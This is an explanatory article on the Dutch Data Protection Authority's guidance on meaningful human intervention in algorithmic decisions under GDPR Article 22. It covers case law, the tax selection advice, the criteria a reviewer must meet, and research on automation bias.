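# The Dutch Data Protection Authority on meaningful human intervention in algorithmic decisions

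## When does European law require a human in an automated decision?

An algorithm can score a loan application or rank job applicants before anyone at the bank or company has looked at them. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's general law on the use of personal data, in principle forbids organisations to leave a decision to a machine alone if it has serious consequences for the person. An organisation can stay outside the ban through what is usually called meaningful human intervention, in which a person who can really assess and change the algorithm's outcome reviews it before it affects someone.

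The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), the Dutch Data Protection Authority, enforces the GDPR in the Netherlands and has also supervised algorithms and artificial intelligence there since 2023. Aleid Wolfsen chaired the AP in 2025, when it published guidance on meaningful human intervention. Geert Potjewijd, a corporate lawyer, took over as chair on 1 August 2026. He spent decades defending companies such as Meta and TikTok against privacy claims, according to Dutch News' *Big tech lawyer to chair Dutch privacy watchdog AP* (2026).

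### The terms of Article 22

Article 22(1) of the GDPR gives everyone the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing, including profiling, if that decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The Court of Justice of the European Union reads this right as a general prohibition, so the controller (the organisation that decides why and how to process personal data, and is responsible for that processing) must make its process lawful whether or not anyone objects. Article 11 of the Law Enforcement Directive contains a similar ban for police and prosecutors.

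The AP interpreted these terms in its *Advies artikel 22 AVG en geautomatiseerde selectie-instrumenten*, a letter of 10 October 2024 to the State Secretary responsible for the tax administration (AVG is the Dutch abbreviation for the GDPR). It reads "decision" broadly, to cover any choice by a system that has consequences for an individual. The AP thinks "act" or "choice" would have suited Article 22 better, because *besluit* ("decision") has a narrow, formal meaning in Dutch administrative law. Under that narrower meaning, a computer could change somebody's legal position without making a "decision", and that person would have no protection.

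Profiling is also a broad concept. It means the automated use of personal data to evaluate something about a person, typically by applying a general assumption to an individual case. If an office picks out every claim above a certain amount because claims of that size tend to carry some risk, the AP calls this profiling. If the office does so because the law sets a particular rate for that amount, it is only applying a rule to a fact. A system that marks 1% of applications as risky also profiles the other 99%, because it gives them a low-risk profile. Article 22 does not forbid profiling in itself. The ban applies when sufficiently important consequences follow automatically.

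The test therefore depends almost entirely on the decision's effects. A legal effect is a change in someone's legal position, such as a fine or a tax assessment, and is usually easy to identify. A "similarly significant" effect is much harder to identify. Under the European guidelines on automated decisions, which the EU's data protection authorities adopted in 2017 and revised in 2018, the relevant factors are whether the decision can substantially affect a person's circumstances, behaviour or choices, how long the effect lasts, and whether it may exclude or discriminate. According to the AP, having to send in more information does not normally qualify, nor does a higher chance that an error in one's own application is discovered. The AP considers that a risk label readily qualifies if an authority shares it with other authorities or if it continues to disadvantage a person for years.

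There is little case law on this point. The AP relies on two judgments of 4 April 2023 in which the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on drivers' claims against the ride-hailing platforms Ola and Uber. Automated profiling in those cases affected how much work drivers received, and therefore their income, or produced serious allegations that could lead to the loss of a driver's taxi licence. It also mattered that successive decisions had financial consequences. The AP infers from these rulings that favourable decisions fall under Article 22 too. The test is whether this kind of decision could affect people significantly, regardless of its effect in the case at hand.

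### When a human does not count

Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, but under the European guidelines an organisation cannot escape it by having an employee click "approve". The AP quotes the guidelines at the start of *Meaningful Human Intervention*, the draft guidance it put out for comment in March 2025: a controller "cannot avoid the Article 22 provisions by fabricating human involvement", and its oversight must be more than "a token gesture". Under the guidelines, the person must have the authority to change the decision and must take all the relevant data into account. If employees approve the algorithm's outcome with no real assessment, the decision remains solely automated in law.

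The Amsterdam court took the same approach in a judgment of 4 April 2023 about drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated on suspicion of fraud. Uber said its staff had reviewed the cases. The court did not accept that their involvement was much more than symbolic, and it treated the deactivations as solely automated decisions.

In its SCHUFA judgment of 7 December 2023 (case C-634/21), the EU Court went a step further by applying Article 22 where the human decision-maker and the algorithm belonged to different organisations. SCHUFA is a German credit bureau that uses a statistical method to calculate, from personal characteristics, how likely someone is to meet future payment obligations. It supplies this score to its clients, who decide whether to grant loans. The Court held that if the client's decision depends mainly on the score, the bureau's automated production of that score is already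 an automated individual decision under Article 22, even though a human takes the final decision on the loan. The Court reasoned that a narrower reading would leave a gap in protection, because the bureau could stay outside Article 22 even when its score had in effect determined the outcome.

After SCHUFA, an organisation assessing whether Article 22 applies has to ask how closely the person making the final decision follows the score. Having such a person is not enough to rule the article out. The AP describes the case as one where the bank almost always follows the score, but the Court set no percentage above which a bank counts as dependent on it.

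### Review before the effects, and review on request

Article 22(2) lifts the ban if the automated decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if the person has given explicit consent, or if EU or national law authorises the decision and provides suitable measures to protect the person's rights and interests. When the controller relies on the contract or on consent, Article 22(3) gives the person the right to obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision.

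A human can therefore enter the process before or after the applicant receives a decision, and the legal result differs. If a lender's staff genuinely assess every refusal the software proposes before it reaches the applicant, the lender's decisions are not solely automated and need no exception. Another lender lets the software refuse applicants by itself and relies on the contract exception. It must offer human review to any applicant who asks, but even after review the original refusal remains a solely automated decision, which is lawful only if the exception applies.

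The AP wrote the March 2025 draft for human review before a decision takes effect. It considers the same elements relevant to review on request, although it says it did not write the document for that purpose. The two kinds of review are easy to confuse. *Better decision-making with AI* (2025), the AP's July press release, first refers to people's right to human intervention, which is the language of Article 22(3), and then limits the guidance to intervention that keeps a decision outside Article 22(1).

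Dutch law uses the exception for decisions that national law authorises. Article 40 of the Dutch act implementing the GDPR lets public bodies make automated decisions, provided that these are not based on profiling. The legislature had in mind matters with little room for judgement, such as granting child benefit or adjusting a student's grant when a parent's income changes. The AP considers the article seriously defective because it leaves the public body to arrange the suitable measures, whereas the GDPR requires the law itself to bind that body. The AP concludes that this part of Article 40 has no force, and that an automated decision by a public body is lawful only if another statute provides the protection. The General Administrative Law Act can often do so through its duties to give reasons and weigh interests. But the public body must verify this in advance for each process in its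 data protection impact assessment (DPIA), the written risk analysis that the GDPR requires for high-risk processing.

### The tax return as a test case

In March 2024, the government's lawyer wrote an opinion on automated selection tools for tax returns and benefit applications. The State Secretary then asked the AP to advise whether the tax administration needed additional legislation. The AP answered by following an income tax return through the system.

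Software checks every tax return against a set of selection rules. Many rest on general assumptions, for instance that first-time homeowners often make mistakes. If a return meets none of the rules, the system issues the tax assessment without human involvement. If it meets one or more, the system selects it, and an official may handle it manually before the assessment. Since the rules use personal data to predict whether somebody has filed correctly, the AP regards the sorting as profiling, which makes the choice to select a return or let it pass a "decision" too.

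For the returns that pass, the assessment is a second decision. It is fully automated and has a legal effect, so Article 22 applies. But the AP separates this decision from the earlier sorting. The amount follows from figures that the taxpayer, the bank or the employer supplied, and the profile does not affect it. The assessment therefore does not rest on profiling, so Article 40 can authorise it, and the General Administrative Law Act provides sufficient safeguards.

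For the returns that the system picks out, an official checks at least whether the assumption behind the selection is true of this taxpayer. A first-time homeowner may turn out to have filled in everything correctly. The AP counts this as meaningful human intervention, so the resulting assessment falls outside Article 22, unless the official does not know how the selection rule works. (What else a reviewer must know and be free to do is the subject of the later guidance.)

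Selection can also affect people apart from the final assessment. The AP does not regard extra questions, a later assessment or even a full audit of a business's books as significant in themselves. It does consider the effect significant if being selected one year becomes the reason for being selected the next, with a full check each time, or if a rule structurally exposes certain groups to a much higher chance of corrections and investigations. The tax administration should then change or drop the rule. The legislature should consider a specific law to permit such an effect only if it is necessary, for example when risk profiles are shared to combat fraud.

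From this, the AP derived five conditions under which a public body may use automated risk selection without specific legislation. The body must investigate and counter the risk of discrimination beforehand, and check periodically whether discrimination still occurs. The selection may have consequences only after meaningful human intervention, and it may not automatically have other significant effects. The person concerned must be able to know about the selection. The AP had not investigated whether the tax administration met these conditions in practice, but it later pressed the administration for a plan to test its selection tools against them.

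### Is this reading too lenient?

The advice let the government keep its selection tools without passing new laws. In a parliamentary debate on 28 January 2025, the MP Ergin asked whether the EU Court's interpretation in SCHUFA was stricter than the AP's. State Secretary Struycken replied in a letter on 6 March that the AP had applied SCHUFA to Dutch practice without weakening it (Tweede Kamer, *Verwerking en bescherming persoonsgegevens*, 2025). The Court had made clear that a human's presence is not enough, and the AP likewise requires an official who can judge whether the selection was justified in the individual case.

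A factual difference between the cases supports this answer. A SCHUFA score largely determined whether a person got credit, while a flag on a tax return determines who will look at it, and that official may well accept the return as filed. But this difference holds only if the official judges the return independently of the flag. If officials in practice correct whatever the system flags, the tax case begins to resemble the credit case.

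The legal scholar Fatma Çapkurt raised two other objections in the *Nederlands Juristenblad*, a Dutch law journal, on 18 April 2025. She found the five conditions hard to understand in light of Article 22, because they do not determine whether a decision rests solely on profiling. She also argued that the AP had overlooked the right to respect for private life, which a public body may restrict only on the basis of legislation. The MP Van Nispen put her points to the government, and Van Marum and Struycken (2025) replied on 1 July in *Vragen van het lid Van Nispen (SP) aan de Minister en Staatssecretaris*.

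The two state secretaries partly conceded the first objection. They found it understandable that the conditions do not quite match Article 22, since the AP had written them for situations outside the ban. They also agreed that any restriction on private life needs a clear and foreseeable law, and added that the statute that gives a public body its task also contains the legal basis for processing personal data. This does not really answer Çapkurt's point, because it leaves open whether a statute that merely assigns a task is specific enough to make profiling foreseeable to the people being profiled.

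The government's position also depends on officials' daily practice, which it had not yet surveyed. As far as state secretaries Van Marum and Struycken knew, public bodies used risk selection only to decide whether to make enquiries or take other action, and consequences followed only after meaningful human intervention. Yet they agreed with Van Nispen that without clear documentation it is practically impossible to establish whether a decision rests solely on profiling. They nonetheless declined parliament's request to publish all of the government's profiling algorithms, and referred instead to a public register for high-impact algorithms and to a study of cases by public service agencies. Asked how substantial the intervention has to be, they answered that nobody had settled this definitively, and pointed to the guidance that the AP was then preparing.

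### From consultation to guidance

According to *Data Protection Authority opened consultation on tools for meaningful human intervention* (2025), by the policy tracker Digital Policy Alert, the AP opened its consultation on 6 March 2025, the date of Struycken's letter. It took comments until 6 April. Its summary of the replies, *Consultatie Betekenisvolle Menselijke Tussenkomst* (2025), is dated May 2025, but PPC Land's *Dutch regulator publishes responses on human oversight in AI decision making* (2025) reports that the AP released it on 3 June. The guidance followed on 23 July, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* (2025).

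Government bodies, companies, trade associations, foundations and academics had replied. Several wanted the AP to explain the rest of Article 22 first, including exactly what a "decision" is and when it affects someone significantly. They asked for clear definitions, more legal interpretation and practical examples. A few asked about review on request under Article 22(3), and several asked what legal status the document would have.

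In July the AP described the guidance as practical help with an educational purpose. It left out the definitions of "decision" and "significantly", and announced that it would work on "significantly affected" and on the information that people must receive. The guidance therefore creates no new obligations. A controller can skip one of its questions without breaking a rule, but it violates Article 22 if its reviewers rubber-stamp significant decisions and no exception applies. The guidance still matters in practice because the AP also enforces the GDPR. The AP could not have settled the meaning of "significantly" in any case because, as it pointed out in its 2024 advice, the term is a concept of EU law, and a national authority may not define it bindingly and exhaustively.

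The AP has since published draft guidelines on explaining automated decisions to the people concerned. *Dutch DPA draft guidelines on the right to explanation in ADM*, by Bodewits, Flamant and Baltus, summarises them for companies. In their *Welkomstbrief aan de nieuwe voorzitter van de Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens* (2026), Amnesty International and the digital rights group Bits of Freedom told Potjewijd, the new chair, that the time for raising awareness was over and the AP should enforce more, because organisations know their obligations and refuse to change. That may be true of the police and benefit authorities the letter focuses on, but it fits less well with the consultation, where respondents were still asking what the basic terms of Article 22 mean.

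### The proposal to amend Article 22

The text of the law might change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's digital legislation. It would have recast Article 22 as a list of cases in which solely automated decisions are allowed, and made clear that a decision can be "necessary" for a contract even if a human could have taken it. EDRi (2026), a European network of digital rights organisations, objected that this moves the article away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. The changes would probably have brought more decisions under the contract exception, so that humans would have reviewed some decisions only on request instead of before they took effect.

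The governments of the member states, which negotiate in the Council of the EU, were not convinced. On 20 February 2026 the Council's presidency circulated a first compromise draft, the *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026). In *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), the network EDRi found that the draft appeared to drop the change to Article 22. The Council announced its negotiating position on 21 October in *Digital rulebook* (2026). White's summary, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, covers the definition of personal data, AI training, cookies and incident reporting, and doesn't mention any amendment of Article 22.

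Negotiations between the institutions cannot start until the European Parliament has its own position. The Swedish business federation Svenskt Näringsliv reported in *Digital Omnibus* that Parliament had paused work on the package because its largest group, the EPP, was split. For now, the 2016 wording of Article 22 remains in force.

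## What must a reviewer know and be free to do?

In the annexes to an August 2025 letter, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Bijlagen bij brief van 8 augustus 2025 (2025-007107)* (2025), the AP told the Dutch tax administration that human intervention is meaningful if a human's assessment, rather than the computer, determines the consequences. The guidance on meaningful human intervention breaks this down into four groups of criteria. The human group covers what reviewers weigh and know. The process group covers when they step in, how much time they have and whether they can overrule the algorithm. The technology and design group covers how software and screens influence reviewers, and the governance group covers training, monitoring and final responsibility.

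The AP warned in its March 2025 draft that the draft is not a checklist, because not every question will fit every process and the circumstances of each case are decisive. The July version has the same groups, according to Digital Government's *Practical guidelines for algorithmic decision-making* (2025), a Dutch government notice.

### Facts the algorithm does not have

The relevant data a reviewer must consider can include facts the algorithm did not process. In one of the AP's examples, an algorithm treats an empty address field as suspicious, but the person has a protected address. In another, it flags a warehouse worker as an underperformer for clocking in late, and a reviewer quickly notices that the worker was at the dentist. An algorithm may also misread an amount as exceptionally high because of a misplaced comma and signal fraud. The AP warns that a decision may still count as solely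 automated if reviewers are not free to decide whether such facts matter.

The AP suggests that controllers and reviewers work out together which factors the algorithm should assess and which need a person. Software can check whether a job applicant has the required years of experience, but judging the writing in a cover letter generally takes a human. Reviewers should be able to consider factors not listed in advance, and sometimes to contact the person concerned.

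The GDPR limits how much more information a reviewer can gather, because it requires organisations to use no more personal data than they need and has stricter rules for sensitive data such as health information. People may also find a request for more information unpleasant, and the AP adds that further investigation could itself significantly affect them. The AP said in its 2024 tax advice that having to send in more information normally doesn't have a significant effect, so its warning presumably concerns more intrusive enquiries.

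### Discretion, dignity and bias

People also assess the same facts differently from algorithms. The AP's English text calls this "discretion", while the Dutch text calls it *menselijk inzicht*, or human insight. Scholars have described it as empathy, conscience, experience or moral ability, and the AP concedes that, of all its questions, this one may have the least clear answer.

According to the draft, discretion may protect human dignity. The AP did not explain why, and its summary of the consultation replies shows that respondents asked it to. The likely reason is that an algorithm applies general patterns. If it rejects an applicant because similar people did badly, nobody has yet considered that applicant as an individual. Respondents also pointed to a more practical purpose of discretion, which is to allow exceptions. Developers who turn a policy into code have to choose which unusual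 situations to provide for, and a reviewer can deal with the ones they missed.

Reviewers can find it hard to defend their own judgement against a score, though. The AP describes software that infers leadership qualities from an applicant's writing style and awards a 9. An interviewer who thinks the candidate lacks those qualities may start to doubt their own judgement because it is harder to explain than the score, even though they have spoken to the candidate and the software has only analysed a letter. To test whether reviewers have enough discretion, the AP suggests asking them to decide several cases before they see any input from the algorithm, and then comparing the results.

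The AP acknowledges that people may have biases that an algorithm lacks, judge some variables less accurately and struggle to consider many factors at once. Removing human bias can even be a reason to use an algorithm. Employers can also distort a reviewer's judgement. In another of the AP's examples, an intermediary that handles insurance claims tells its reviewers not to decide in the policyholder's favour too often. More discretion therefore doesn't guarantee a fairer outcome, but it does ensure that a person could have reached a different one, which keeps the decision outside Article 22.

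### Knowledge of the decision and of the algorithm

A competent reviewer needs the knowledge and skills to make the decision, and at least a general understanding of how the algorithm reaches its results. The AP's questions for organisations include whether reviewers know basic statistics, which factors they know the algorithm uses, and whether they could make the decision without it. The July guidance also expects adequate AI literacy, according to Digital Policy Alert. Several respondents had asked the AP to pay attention to AI literacy.

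One person may not have all the skills a reviewer needs. Judging an algorithm's output can be more complex than making the decision unaided, and a doctor who specialises in a disease can't always specialise in the software that helps diagnose it. The Dutch Data Protection Authority (AP) therefore proposes a "team in the loop", in which the people who decide about the individual work with colleagues who can evaluate the algorithm. The AP also uses the term when different people step in at different points of the process, and when several reviewers share the mental burden of a decision.

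The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises data processing by the EU's own institutions, wants more than one reviewer so that they can check decisions independently. Its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026), a self-assessment tool for those institutions, specifies at least two reviewers for decisions with legal effects or a high impact on someone's rights, and a documented procedure for settling disagreements between them. A second reviewer can catch the first one's mistake, but this doesn't make up for missing knowledge if neither understands the algorithm. By contrast, the AP's team pools knowledge, but it adds a check on the final judgement only if the colleagues assess the case separately.

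### When the human steps in

An algorithm can supply a complete outcome for a person to check, or information about one aspect of a case from which a person draws a conclusion. The AP gives the example of a school. Software may label a pupil a "slacker", or it may give a teacher various data about the pupil and leave the conclusion to the teacher.

The AP considers review less meaningful if the human only checks a finished outcome, especially when it is unclear how the algorithm reached it, because the decision has essentially already been made. The reviewer must then find a reason to depart from an existing answer instead of working one out. The AP thinks a thorough analysis before the final decision can still be meaningful. Reviewers can also step in more than once, for instance by checking the algorithm's input data, then its partial results, and finally the outcome.

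Some respondents wanted a stricter rule, under which an algorithm should never present the reviewer with a final decision. The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), a non-profit organisation that commented on the draft, wrote that the algorithm's role "must be supportive - not decisive or controlling". In its draft, the AP only asks organisations to consider which of these roles their algorithm plays. On fraud, the AP has since taken a position close to theirs. In July 2026 it wanted a human, not an algorithm, always to assess fraud signals first, according to Drimble's *Niet AI, maar de mens moet fraudesignalen verwerken, vindt de privacywaakhond* (2026).

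### Time and support

The AP says that the less time reviewers have, the less meaningful their intervention is. It gives no minimum, because the time needed depends on the decision, but it warns against daily quotas and commercial targets. A recruiter who must clear 200 applications in an eight-hour day has less than two and a half minutes for each, including any phone call to an applicant.

The AP's main evidence here is Wagner's *Liable, but Not in Control?* (2019), which looked at people who moderated posts on a large social network after an algorithm had flagged them. The moderators worked in difficult conditions for low pay, typically with a few seconds per item, and the jobs did not attract people with legal or technical qualifications. Wagner concluded that it would be hard to call them decision-makers, and that part of the reason for employing them seemed to be "to suggest human agency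 when there is actually very little". Removing a post does not always affect its author as seriously as Article 22 requires, so the example does not necessarily involve unlawful decision-making. It does show that an organisation can have a person review every item and still get very little human judgement.

The EDPS is more specific than the AP about workload. Its checklist includes a maximum number of cases per shift, no other tasks during review, and compulsory breaks for people who make high-stakes or emotionally demanding decisions. The AP covers the strain on reviewers under "support", asking whether they can turn to a confidential adviser or to each other, and whether training deals with resilience. One respondent recommended a written escalation procedure for reviewers who doubt the algorithm or its outcome. That would help with uncertainty as well as stress, since a reviewer who has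 no one to raise a doubt with may approve the outcome anyway.

### Authority on paper and in practice

A reviewer must be allowed to overrule the algorithm and must do so when necessary. Practical obstacles can prevent this even when the reviewer has formal permission. In one of the AP's examples, a manager sees that monitoring software has attached a poor performance alert to the wrong employee, but nobody has told the manager how to change anything in the system.

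The AP's real-life case comes from Poland, where all public job centres had to use a profiling algorithm between 2014 and 2019. Before that, staff assessed unemployed people's vulnerability using legally defined characteristics such as age, single parenthood or long-term unemployment. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska's *What Makes an Ideal Unemployed Person?* (2020) recounts criticism that the older system was opaque, left room for officials' discretion, varied by region and gave more skilled people better access to help.

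The new system used eight pieces of information from registration and 15 from an interview at the computer, according to HIIG, a Berlin institute for internet research. The question about the main obstacle to finding work had 22 fixed answers, although the interview questions seemed open. Each entry received between 0 and 8 points, according to GISWatch, a publication on digital rights. The total put the person in one of three profiles, which determined what assistance they could apply for. Profile I covered 2% of unemployed people, profile II 65% and profile III 33%.

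Staff could correct the profile, but the AP reports that they rarely went against it. The AP gives no override rate. The staff handbook stated that the system recorded every change, and staff feared punishment for errors. One adviser recalled that a trainer who had helped design the tool warned staff not to correct profiles "because the Ministry will check it" and they would have to explain themselves.

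The AP took this from *When a Human Says "No" to a Computer* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, 2022), a case study that combined interviews, documents and statistics. Staff were critical of the algorithm but still reluctant to override it, so blind trust cannot fully explain their reluctance. The researchers found that policy and organisation both played a role, and did not attribute the reluctance to fear of punishment alone. They also found that some staff quietly worked around the system without openly correcting it, so the recorded corrections understate how much influence staff had. *How Context Matters* (Sztandar-Sztanderska, 2025), a later analysis of the Polish case, added factors related to professionalism and technology. A study of one system cannot establish how much each factor would matter elsewhere, but it is good evidence that a formal power to override can go largely unused.

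The AP's remedy is not entirely clear. The AP says in its draft that organisations should not punish reviewers for mistakes, but also that incorrect decisions may still have consequences for them. The trainer's warning suggests where to draw the line. Polish staff expected to have to explain themselves if they changed a profile, which made agreeing with the algorithm the safe choice. An organisation can remove that advantage by asking for reasons whether reviewers accept or change the algorithm's outcome, and the AP wants training to prepare reviewers to justify either decision.

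CAIDP's submission raises the same difficulty, as it would require intervention to be "active, informed, empowered, and accountable". The first three conditions largely match the AP's criteria that reviewers should make a real assessment, understand what they are assessing and be able to change it. Accountability is compatible with these criteria if the organisation answers for the process. If it mainly means blaming individual reviewers, it could make them less willing to use their power. The EDPS addresses this by giving staff formal authority, without risk of reprisal, to halt an entire system when they suspect a systemic problem.

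### One application, reviewed twice

Suppose a company is hiring a team leader. Its software scores applicants out of ten on their experience, gaps in their employment and the style of their cover letter. One applicant gets a 4, mainly because of a two-year gap. The table compares a formal review of that application with a meaningful one.

| Criterion | Review as a formality | Meaningful review |
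| --- | --- | --- |
| Relevant factors | The recruiter sees the score and a summary. | The recruiter reads the application and learns that the applicant spent the gap caring for a parent. |
| Discretion | The recruiter must reject everyone below 5. | The recruiter may decide that the applicant's voluntary work shows leadership. |
| Competence | The recruiter doesn't know what lowers a score. | The recruiter knows the job and knows that gaps lower the score. An analyst helps with technical questions. |
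| Timing | The rejection letter is ready and needs only a click. | The recruiter forms a view before seeing the score. |
| Time | The recruiter has 200 files to clear that day. | The recruiter has time to call the applicant. |
| Authority | Only an override requires an explanation to the manager. | The recruiter can invite the applicant, and gives reasons for either choice. |
| Support | The recruiter works alone. | The recruiter can ask a colleague or escalate a doubt. |

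The second recruiter may still reject the applicant, for example because another candidate has managed a team before. Both files would then contain a low score and a rejection approved by a human. The second review is meaningful because the recruiter could have invited the applicant and had enough information to know when to do so.

Most real processes will fall somewhere between the two columns, and the AP has not said how many weaknesses are too many. A process that is strong on most points may still fall short. In its August 2025 annexes, the AP wrote that time pressure or an unclear system can hinder a reviewer so much that the decision counts as solely automated.

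### What if nobody can explain the model?

The competence criterion is hardest to meet with machine learning, where a computer uses data to determine the link between input and output. Some respondents told the AP that meaningful intervention is impossible if nobody can explain the data and the algorithm in terms people understand. Others pointed to explainable AI, a group of techniques for explaining a model's output.

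In the March 2025 draft, the AP took a position between these two. It thought organisations can generally arrange meaningful review well for algorithms that follow fixed rules ("if X, then Y"), but that the complexity of machine learning can be a problem. In a footnote it added that meaningful intervention may sometimes be possible with machine learning too, since techniques under development may provide sufficient insight. It also observed that reviewers who lack insight into the algorithm would essentially have to redo the whole assessment.

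When the AP restated the July guidance to the tax administration in August, it still required a general understanding. An official must know at least in outline how a tool selects a tax return, and how their own assessment affects the final decision. The AP did not add a separate rule for unexplainable models, so in the restatement it neither ruled them out nor accepted explanation techniques as sufficient.

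The AP was more definite in April 2026, in its draft on explaining automated decisions to the people concerned. Digital Policy Alert's *Data Protection Authority closes consultation on guidance addressing the right to explanation* (2026) reports that the AP distinguishes simple models, models that extra techniques can make transparent, and opaque ones such as large neural networks. For opaque models, the AP considers an adequate explanation currently unachievable. One technique it discusses is showing how the data would have to change to produce a different outcome, but Bodewits and colleagues note that it cautions that organisations may have to supplement such explanations.

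That draft is about solely automated decisions, and a reviewer doesn't need quite the same explanation as an applicant. The applicant wants to know why they were rejected, but the reviewer has to recognise when the score is likely to be wrong, and an explanation may not help with that. Simmons & Simmons' *EDPS Publishes Report on Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making*, a law firm's summary, reports the EDPS's warning that an explanation does not necessarily enable people to see that a system is unsuitable for a particular situation, and may even make them rely on the system too much. Knowing how often a model errs is useful, but a recruiter can't tell from an average error rate whether the score for a particular applicant is wrong.

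Much therefore depends on whether the reviewer could make the decision without the algorithm. A recruiter can read the application, interview the candidate and disregard a score that nobody can explain. This would be meaningful review even with an opaque model, although it loses much of the time the software was supposed to save. But if a model predicts a risk from thousands of data points and no employee could estimate that risk independently, the reviewer has nothing to compare the score with. The sceptical respondents then seem right, unless a technique gives a reason for the score that the reviewer can check against the facts of the case.

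CAIDP would require organisations to terminate a system once human control is no longer possible. The GDPR does not go that far, because an organisation without meaningful review can still rely on one of the exceptions in Article 22(2). But its decisions are then solely automated, and it must give the people concerned an explanation. The AP considers it unlikely that an organisation can do this if its model is opaque.

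## Why do reviewers defer to algorithms, and how can an organisation tell?

A reviewer can have the knowledge, time and authority to reject a wrong score and still approve it. One common reason is automation bias, the tendency to trust an algorithm's output more than its accuracy warrants. In its March 2025 draft, the AP warned that people accept output as true too quickly and may then ignore their own knowledge or observations. Organisations can make this worse by describing the software as more reliable than people, so the AP suggests they examine how their staff talk about the software.

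Some reviewers make the opposite mistake and distrust an algorithm even when they know it is more accurate than they are. This is called algorithmic aversion, and according to the AP it often arises when algorithms make decisions about people, such as on visas or loans. A distrustful reviewer isn't rubber-stamping, so the decision probably stays outside Article 22, but the reviewer may bring back the human bias that the algorithm was supposed to reduce. Telling reviewers to be suspicious is therefore not enough, because they have to recognise which outcomes are wrong.

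The AP's example of automation bias comes from the London police. According to its draft, Fussey and Murray found that officers overestimated the reliability of live facial recognition "three times more often" than was justified. The AP doesn't say how many matches this figure is based on. The figure also describes past use of the technology, so it doesn't measure how officers treat current systems.

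The EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) describes a 2023 study in which 27 radiologists assessed 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. When the suggestions were wrong, the radiologists became significantly less accurate, whatever their level of experience. In a 2021 experiment, 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for patients described on paper. Their accuracy fell when they received a wrong recommendation with a short, easily understood explanation, which suggests that a simple explanation can make a wrong answer more convincing.

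### Errors of omission and commission

According to the AP's summary of the consultation replies, respondents asked it to distinguish two kinds of error that automation bias can cause. In an error of commission, a person acts on a wrong output, for example by stopping someone's benefit because of a mistaken fraud flag. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the algorithm flagged nothing, and so misses, for example, an obviously false claim.

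Errors of omission are harder to find, because many organisations, including the Dutch tax administration, show reviewers only flagged cases. Respondents also mentioned the "what you see is all there is" problem, in which people concentrate on the information in front of them and forget what may be missing. A reviewer who sees that an employee clocked in late may not think to ask why.

### Following the algorithm for some people only

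Reviewers can also follow the algorithm for one group of people but rely on their own judgement for another, which respondents called "selective automation bias". Suppose software recommends refusing two loan applicants from different groups who have the same finances. The reviewer phones one to ask about a missed payment, but simply approves the refusal of the other. Either decision could look reasonable by itself, so the unfairness shows only when somebody compares how reviewers treat the two groups.

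Some evidence comes from American courts, where judges use risk assessments that predict whether a defendant will reoffend or miss a court date. *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts* (Green and Chen, 2020) cites an experiment in which 340 judges made simulated sentencing decisions. Seeing a risk assessment made the judges more likely to imprison a poor defendant and less likely to imprison a well-off one. The paper also cites studies of real courts in which judges using these tools often treated Black defendants more harshly than similar white defendants.

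A reviewer may agree with a score without deferring to it. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025), a study of criminal courts, found that judges in pretrial hearings selectively invoked risk scores to justify punitive measures. Such a judge may have reached the decision independently and cited the score to support it. An organisation that only counts how often decisions match the scores can't distinguish this selective use from automation bias.

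### An experiment with a discriminatory algorithm

The European Commission's science service, the Joint Research Centre, tested whether human reviewers would stop an algorithm from discriminating (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*). In the summer of 2023, it recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose whom to hire or lend to. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed sums or decided how much of a loan to repay, and the professionals earned more if they picked someone who had done well.

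Of the professionals, 460 chose without AI. Another 474 received advice from a "fair" model that ignored gender and nationality, and 477 from a "generic" model that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told this last group that relying on the model might lead them to discriminate.

The participants were just as likely to follow the generic model as the fair one. Those who chose without AI tended to favour women. The fair model removed this preference, while the generic model turned it into discrimination against women. The fair model did not reduce bias based on nationality.

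Yet even when the model rated one applicant clearly higher, participants chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, although most would have earned more by always following the advice. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe the behaviour as algorithm aversion rather than automation bias. The result suggests that frequent disagreement does not necessarily indicate good oversight, because participants rejected much of the advice and the advice they followed still pushed their choices in a discriminatory direction.

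The experiment is evidence against relying on warnings alone, although choosing between strangers in a table is simpler than real recruitment and some participants questioned which characteristics the researchers had included. The AP wants training to cover both automation bias and algorithmic aversion, and the EDPS points to research in which trainees became less biased after experiencing the system's failures directly. In interviews after the experiment, participants also said they would put their company's interests above their own view of fairness, which knowing more about algorithms would not change.

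### How the screen influences the reviewer

The AP also looks at how software design can cause deference. A red risk score can suggest fraud before the reviewer has opened the file, so the AP recommends a more neutral presentation. A screen that offers only "yes" and "no" can rule out a tailored solution that the reviewer would have found without the algorithm.

A reviewer who sees only a risk score of 0.5 doesn't know what it is based on or whether other people usually score higher, so they have no grounds for disagreeing with it. The AP suggests showing which factors produced the score and how reliable it is, although the experiment with clinicians is a reason to test such explanations before relying on them.

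More information isn't always better, because an algorithm may use hundreds or thousands of data points and nobody can weigh them all. A reviewer with too much to read will probably rely on the score, which seems to summarise everything. The AP's example of poor presentation is the American warship USS Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian passenger aircraft in 1988. The screen didn't clearly show the aircraft's movements, so the crew had to compare data manually and calculate in their heads or on scrap paper.

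The order of the information matters because people tend to use what they see first as the reference point for later judgements, which is known as anchoring. If a file opens with the label "potential fraudster", the reviewer is likely to read an ordinary mistake as a sign of fraud. Even a neutral order can have an effect. The AP warns that if a list of people is sorted alphabetically by town, someone from Amsterdam may be more likely to be investigated further than someone from Zoetermeer.

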